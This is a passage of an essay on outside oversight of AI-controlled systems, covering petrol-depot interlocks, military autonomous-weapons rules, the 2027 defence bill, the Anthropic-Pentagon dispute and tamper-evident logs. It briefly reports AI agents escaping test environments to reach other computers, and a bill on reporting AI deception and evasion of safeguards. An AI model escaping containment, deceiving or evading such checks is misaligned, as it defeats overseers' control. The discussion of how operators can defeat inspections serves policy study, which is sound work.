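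This is a good argument for letting companies produce the evidence, but not for letting them decide whether it is enough. The crucial facts about MCAS took no rare expertise to understand. It relied on one sensor, it could act repeatedly, and its authority had quadrupled. An FAA engineer with the right documents could have understood this in an hour. The certification engineers lacked that information, and the delegated staff who might have supplied it worked for a company that had a delivery schedule to meet.

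An interlock makes the regulator's job easier still. To judge the petrol tank, an inspector needs to understand level sensors, valves and pipes, which inspectors have understood for decades. The inspector doesn't need to interpret the AI's weights if the approval assumes the AI will do the worst it can. The expertise argument is much stronger where no simple safeguard exists, as with a car that has to recognise a construction zone. Even then, a regulator can judge behaviour instead of code, as the DMV did, and hire specialists to design the tests. If the company pays for those specialists, the regulator should choose them.

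Regulators will still delegate some approvals, so it matters which ones they keep. The 737 MAX case suggests they should keep approval of any automatic function that depends on one sensor, and of any increase in what such a function may do. There are few enough of these decisions for a small office to review.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

A supplier might update an AI controller every week. If a regulator took three months to review each version, a dozen more would arrive before it finished the first. Freezing the model would solve that problem but would also delay fixes to the controller.

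California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* distinguishes applications for an original permit, a renewal and a modification. When Waymo expanded its service area and introduced a new vehicle, it also had to update its passenger safety plan, which the California Public Utilities Commission approved in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Similarly, under the AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as substantial if the supplier planned it, assessed it in advance and described it in the original file.

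For the tank, a regulator could approve limits for the AI controller instead of approving each version of it. The depot could then install updates that stay within those limits, and would need permission for any that exceed them.

| Change | What it could undermine | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, same limits | The assumed number of demands on the trip | The depot tests it and tells the regulator |
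| Retraining on the depot's own records | The same, if staff used to fill past the alarms | The depot, after checking the data for such habits |
| Higher fill level or a second inlet | The time the trip needs to act | The regulator, beforehand |
| Access to trip settings or maintenance schedules | Protection against bypass and tampering | The regulator, beforehand |

The limits need to be physical where possible, such as a conventional limiter at 14.2 metres. Otherwise the depot depends on the new version to stay within the limits, when only the old version has been shown to do so.

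Somebody also has to notice when an update that seemed harmless was not, and trips are too rare to give a quick warning. Suppose the depot was approved on the assumption of one demand on the trip every ten years, and two demands within two years trigger a new review. If the assumption is right, the rule causes a needless review in about 2% of two-year periods. But if an update has raised the rate to one a year, there is a 41% chance that two years will pass without a review.

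Alarms would reveal the change much sooner. The high alarm is at 14.4 metres, so a model that fills the tank to 14.6 metres sets it off at every delivery, and the alarm count would rise on the first day. Supervisors at Buncefield had also been filling tanks past their alarms, so the count should go automatically to someone outside the depot who can order it to stop filling.

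## Deployment with little outside oversight

The sixth premise of the independent-safeguard argument is that somebody with the power to stop operation checks that the other five stay true. A petrol depot can send its alarm counts to a regulator, but some operators of AI-controlled systems have nobody who can do this check, because the system is secret, the law exempts it, or the regulator couldn't interpret the figures.

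### The parts of oversight

An outside body can stop unsafe operation only if it knows the system is in use, has access to evidence about it, is competent to judge that evidence, and has the power to order a stop. If each condition were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be met only 41% of the time.

| | Classified weapon | System exempted as research | Small waterworks |
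|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Officials and some legislators | Often only the developer | The regulator knows the plant, but perhaps not that it uses AI |
| Access | People with security clearance | The developer | An inspector can ask for records |
| Competence | Military testers, if there are enough of them | Mostly the developer's own staff | Engineers who know pumps and chemistry but not AI |
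| Power | The department that wants the weapon | Nobody outside, until the system leaves the laboratory | The regulator |

A classified weapons programme usually has no independent overseer with the power to halt it. Cleared testers can obtain and understand the evidence, but the person who can halt the programme typically wants it to succeed. Congress can withhold money, but it gets most of its information about secret weapons from the Pentagon. Relations between the two were poor in 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes public disagreements over the Iran War and the firing of senior military leaders.

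The main obstacle to overseeing a system exempted as research is that outsiders don't know about it. If the developer doesn't have to disclose that the system exists, a regulator's skill and legal powers make no difference.

A small waterworks' inspector may have the authority to shut it down but lack the expertise to know what to ask about a model that doses chlorine. In the United States, regulators also have little access to information about such risks. Water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have assessed their risks, including risks to automated systems, but they don't submit the assessments. Smaller utilities don't have to certify anything. In 2023 the agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections, then withdrew the instruction after several states and two water associations sued.

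The waterworks is also the easiest of the three to fix. If the chlorine pump is too small to deliver a dangerous dose, the inspector can assess the pump without assessing the model.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

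That phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who launches a drone into a defined area for a defined time may already have exercised an appropriate level of judgement. The phrase is flexible because the right level differs between a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it has lacked a clear definition. An inspector has no test for "appropriate" comparable to measuring whether a valve closes within a minute.

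The directive is more specific about who must approve a weapon. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, three senior officials have to agree: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research. Their questions would be familiar to a safety engineer:

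- Does the weapon complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions?
- Does the design minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks?
- Have realistic tests shown how it performs against an enemy who adapts?
- Can trained operators understand its display, and does it resist tampering?

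The directive also requires new tests after changes to a weapon, to confirm that its safety features still work. On paper, this is better than what many chemical plants do after a model is retrained.

Three features weaken the review. All the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when weapons are most likely to be rushed. And several categories don't need a senior review, including supervised weapons that target objects rather than people and defend a crewed base or ship against sudden attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, guarding a base against missiles, appears to be exempt, although Patriots destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003.

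Which weapons the officials see also depends on the definitions. Suppose an operator sends a drone to a petrol station and its AI picks out a propane tank on arrival. A developer could argue that the operator selected a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous and exempt. A critic could reply that the AI chose what to hit. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on the meaning of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap. The same problem arises when an AI supplier decides whether its own update is significant.

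A law passed in December 2024 requires the Defense Department to report annually through 2029 to the defence committees in Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. This lets a small group of outsiders know what the department has approved, but gives them no veto over individual weapons.

### The 2027 defence bill

A directive is the department's own rule, so a Secretary of Defense can rewrite it without a vote. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of the directive into law through the annual bill that authorises defence spending. Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association describes the committee's text as largely endorsing lethal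 autonomous weapons and urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

The text would write the directive's review process into law and list what a weapon must have.

| Requirement in the committee's text | What it would add | What would still need settling |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for intervening or terminating | A way to stop an attack under way | Whether it must work when the enemy jams the link |
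| Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | A backup to the AI | Whether a person can take over in the seconds available |
| Adequate monitoring data for controllers | A chance to notice an error | Whether any of the data comes from outside the weapon |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Evidence after a mistake | What counts as the "logic" of a neural network |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Warning before a disaster | Who reads it and can act on it |

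The text would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but this text would not include that ban.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would do the testing and would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and the Secretary of Defense had already cut its staff by about half in 2025. By the 3/p rule, if the office can run only 100 failure-free trials of a weapon instead of 300, it can claim only that the failure rate is below 3%, not below 1%.

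Another part of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, its commander would be the main operational test authority for such systems. The same officer would then be responsible for getting drones into service and for running the tests that might delay them. The national test office could still check that work if it had enough staff. The bill would also repeal the requirement that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, review missile defence purchases.

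None of this was law by early December. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to include robust limits. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the committee's bill and the one the House had passed in July. Their announcement doesn't mention autonomous weapons, and negotiators often drop or soften one chamber's provisions, so the final text may not match the June wording. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the test office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and an alternative test pathway for some programmes. Those headings don't establish that the committee's safeguards survived, and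 the safeguards remain a proposal unless they are enacted.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist reports that a group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and that countries will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

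Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

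A binding treaty would set a rule, but it would not give outsiders knowledge of the systems or access to them. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell by looking whether a drone needs a person's approval, and a software update can change whether it does. A verifiable treaty would probably have to cover records and tests as well as hardware. The expert group could work on provisions for records and tests even while its members disagree about legal form.

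### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The exemption follows from the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states. It does not cover other purposes. A company that sells the same drone software to an army and a fire service has to comply with the Act for the software it sells to the fire service, and an army that lends its system to a civilian rescue effort can bring that system under the Act.

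Research has two exemptions. One covers systems that their developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a product goes on sale or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. Both are meant to avoid burdening researchers before their work can affect anybody.

Both exemptions depend on a system's purpose, even though the danger comes from the equipment it can move. If an AI opens a petrol valve, the same amount of petrol escapes whether the AI is being used for research or commercially. AI agents can also escape containment before deployment, as some did in 2026 when they left their test environments and reached other people's computers. It would be better to base oversight on what the AI can physically control. A laboratory could keep its exemption while its AI controls a simulation, and lose it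 once the AI can move equipment that could injure somebody outside the experiment.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that built a military AI can perhaps provide outside oversight if the state doesn't. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this idea.

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon, including for classified work. It asked for assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions beyond those imposed by law. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems.

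Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that the law did not yet account for what AI can infer from large collections of data about Americans. The Pentagon argued that the law and elected officials should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and that a contractor should have no veto. It also feared that a supplier could interfere with an operation under way by changing its model or switching it off.

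In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

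One advantage of a supplier's terms as a safeguard is that the supplier is outside the chain of command and probably knows the model's weaknesses better than the customer does. Before any court had ruled, the public also learned from the dispute which uses the two sides disagreed about, something secret reviews rarely reveal.

But a contract term doesn't block a command. The supplier can enforce it only after learning of a breach, and it may see little of what happens on a classified network. Enforcement typically means withdrawing the service, and the customer can then turn to a competitor with looser terms. The supplier can also be the one penalized, as it was here.

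A stronger version, in which the supplier could disable the model remotely as soon as it detected a forbidden use, would create its own hazard. A mistaken signal, or an intruder with the supplier's credentials, could disable a defence system during an attack. This is the Always/Never problem of nuclear weapons, with a company able to disable the system. The Pentagon's concern about control was therefore reasonable, regardless of whether the designation or Anthropic's limits were justified.

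Limits on how a model is used are better built into the equipment. If a language model has no connection to the circuit that releases a weapon, the limit holds no matter who supplies the model, and an official inspector can check the wiring without interpreting terms of use. Surveillance is harder to limit this way, because a model that can read one lawful file can read a million, and no valve or switch separates the two uses.

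### Arrangements that don't need public scrutiny

A secret programme can't publish its safety case, but it can accept checks that reveal little about the programme. Each of the following would detect some problems, but an operator who doesn't want to be checked could defeat any of them.

| Arrangement | What it would detect | How an unwilling operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared inspectors | Missing or disabled safeguards, and practices that differ from the approved ones | Prepare the site in advance, or declare parts of it off limits |
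| A test office outside the chain of command | Failures in realistic conditions | Cut its budget, script the tests or deploy before it reports |
| Two-person control of bypasses | One person's attempt to disable a safeguard | Choose two people who answer to the same manager |
| Tamper-evident logs | Later changes to the record | Keep events out of the log, or feed it false readings |
| Staged authorisation | Faults common enough to appear in a small deployment | Run the early stages in easy conditions, or plead urgency |
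| Confidential incident reporting | Near misses and bad habits that cause no visible damage | Identify and punish reporters, or ignore what they report |
| Protected disclosure | Deliberate concealment by managers | Take away the discloser's security clearance |
| Liability with insurance | Poor practice that an insurer can recognise and price | Claim immunity, or own too little to pay |

Arms control offers the best record of inspecting secret objects. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors carried out 328 inspections of each other's nuclear forces. The host could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. Inspections stopped because of the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Although the inspectors had knowledge, access and competence, they could not force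 an unwilling host to cooperate.

Inspectors inside one country can have more authority. After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010, within the Ministry of Defence but separate from the people who run the aircraft. Such a body is much more useful if its inspections are unannounced. If a depot bypasses its trip on 5% of days, an inspector who arrives on 12 random days a year has a 46% chance of catching the bypass at least once. With a day's warning, the depot can remove the bypass before every visit.

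Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983. Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense instead of to the armed services and also sends reports to Congress. An early case was the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. It performed poorly in realistic trials that the office oversaw, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985. Weinberger was willing to act on the office's evidence, but such willingness is hard to guarantee. A useful reform would be to require the Secretary to explain in writing to the defence committees any decision to put a weapon into service against the office's advice.

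Two-person control has a long history in handling nuclear weapons, but it failed seriously in August 2007. Staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked that the missiles carried no warheads, but none did so properly, apparently because each relied on the others. About 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake.

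Suppose the two people who hold the keys for bypassing an interlock share a manager and a deadline, and their decisions have a correlation of 0.5. If each would approve an improper bypass one time in ten, both would approve it about one time in 18, compared with one in 100 if their decisions were independent. The second key should therefore belong to somebody whose career doesn't depend on keeping the system running. An AI should not hold either key, and neither should an assistant that drafts the justification for both keyholders.

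In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the entry and the previous hash. If somebody edits Tuesday's entry to hide a bypass, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The operator could still recalculate the whole chain, so the system sends its latest hash to an outside body every day. These hashes reveal nothing about the weapon to that body, but an investigator who later obtains the log can check whether it reproduces them.

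If an entry can only be "bypass on" or "bypass off", an outsider could calculate the code for each and see which one matches, so the system must add a long random number to every entry. The system should also write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, so that a missing hour is visible.

A public version of the idea protects the web. Companies that issue websites' identity certificates record them in logs that anyone can search, and in 2015 Google found through these logs that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. For a weapon or a plant, the weak point is the sensor, because even a perfect log will contain wrong readings if the gauge is stuck.

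**Permission in stages.** American regulators traditionally let nuclear plants run tests at up to 5% of full power before allowing them to go higher. An armed force could similarly approve an autonomous weapon for a small number of uses, then for more. If the weapon completes N uses without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/N by the 3/p rule, so the next M uses should bring fewer than 3M/N failures on average. To keep that figure below one, M can be no more than a third of N. Starting from 300 uses without a failure, it would take 13 stages to reach 10,000.

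Few commanders would accept such a slow expansion for a cheap drone, and they may not need to if each failure only wastes the drone. If each failure could kill civilians, the calculation shows how much risk comes with expanding faster. The early stages must also resemble the later ones, because three hundred successes in open desert are little evidence of how the system will perform in a city.

**Reports from inside.** In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1976. NASA runs the system and removes names before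 sharing anything with the aviation regulator. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

The U.S. Senate bill would require some AI companies with Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million to report incidents that compromise their models, as well as worrying behaviour such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action. It covers companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that has. They would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Defense of an acute national security risk, and the Secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. The companies would also have to certify every 90 days that their earlier reports were still accurate. The bill protects classified and proprietary information, so secrecy would not prevent reporting.

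This would give legislators knowledge they now lack. Unlike reports in the aviation system, however, these reports go first to the customer, who may want the programme to continue, and they come from companies instead of from the people who saw the incident. A small drone maker with its own model would fall below the thresholds. The separate repository of military failures and near misses could fill part of the gap if an office outside the operational commands ran it and soldiers could report to it without risk.

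Confidential reports also can't show how often something happens, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent. Ten reports of a drone chasing the wrong vehicle might represent ten events or a thousand, but they are a reason to check the logs.

**Disclosure when managers hide the problem.** Incident reporting works only if the organisation wants to learn. If managers hide a problem, an employee needs a lawful way to take evidence to an inspector general or a legislative committee. The risk to the employee is severe in secret work because losing a security clearance usually means losing the job. Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the US Marine Corps, publicised delays in sending mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq in 2007. The Marine Corps suspended his clearance in 2010, and he returned to work only after a federal whistleblower agency intervened. His disclosure helped get a safer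 vehicle to the troops, but few people would be willing to accept the same treatment. Whistleblower protection would be more credible if the employee's own agency could not decide alone whether to withdraw the clearance.

**Liability and insurance.** An insurer has its own money at stake and can inspect a site privately. Steam boilers are the classic success. From the 1860s, American insurers sent engineers to examine boilers before covering them and refused to insure the dangerous ones.

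Liability gives a company enough reason to prevent accidents only if it can pay for the damage. Suppose an overflow at a depot would cost $500 million and would happen once in 230 years, an expected loss of about $2.2 million a year. Reducing the rate to once in 2,300 years saves the public nearly $2 million a year. If the company owns only $20 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, and the same improvement saves it about $78,000 a year. Compulsory insurance for the full $500 million would restore most of the incentive, as long as the insurer understands the AI well enough to set a price.

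For weapons, liability is much weaker. Governments are largely immune from claims over combat, and insurers commonly exclude war. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about but the government didn't. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose, because one that hides its model's failures in testing could lose this protection.

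These arrangements partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An operator can warn the site before an inspection, but the log would show a bypass removed that morning. Witnesses may also report an event that the operator keeps out of the log. Even together, these arrangements would not stop a government determined to avoid scrutiny, since the same minister may appoint the inspector, fund the test office and control the clearances. At least one recipient of the evidence should therefore answer to another branch of government.

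### The case against more oversight

The objection from speed has strong political support. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon is slow to buy innovative technologies and to apply the lessons of recent battlefields. Delay can kill people too. Suppose a new air defence system would save two lives a month, but has a 10% chance of a fault that would kill 50 people. A two-month test that finds half of such faults would be a mistake on those figures, because it would save 2.5 lives on average and the delay would lead to four deaths.

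The objection fails if the chance of the fault is 20%, because the same test then saves five lives while the delay leads to four deaths. The delay also does less harm if the armed force can use the system in limited conditions during the test. Many of the arrangements above take no time on the day of an attack. Hashes are sent automatically, and a second key is needed only to disable a safeguard. The need for speed is therefore a poor argument against keeping records, though it is a good one against slow approval of every software version.

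The need for secrecy justifies restricting who sees the evidence, but not keeping it from everyone outside the programme. Publishing test results may be dangerous, because an enemy who learns how a weapon responds to jamming can exploit it. But cleared inspectors can see the weapon, legislators can receive a classified report, and others can hold a hash of the evidence without learning its contents. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak, so a programme should give an inspector only the evidence needed to answer one safety question, not the whole design.

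The hardest objection concerns adversaries that accept no oversight. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the most perilous since the Second World War. A military whose drones stop when they lose contact may lose a battle because of that safeguard if its enemy's drones keep going. A government can't answer this objection by saying that its restraint sets a good example.

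This argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Some, such as a requirement to stop when jammed, make a weapon safer but less effective, and a country may reasonably want its rivals to accept the same limit first. Others make a weapon better for the side that owns it. The crew of a Tornado died because a Patriot battery's computer misclassified their aircraft, and restraint by Iraq would not have saved them. Properly testing that computer against friendly aircraft would have helped the coalition whatever the enemy did. Tests for false targets, controls on who can bypass a safeguard, and reports of near misses mostly benefit the side that adopts them, so a government has reason to adopt them without waiting for an international agreement.
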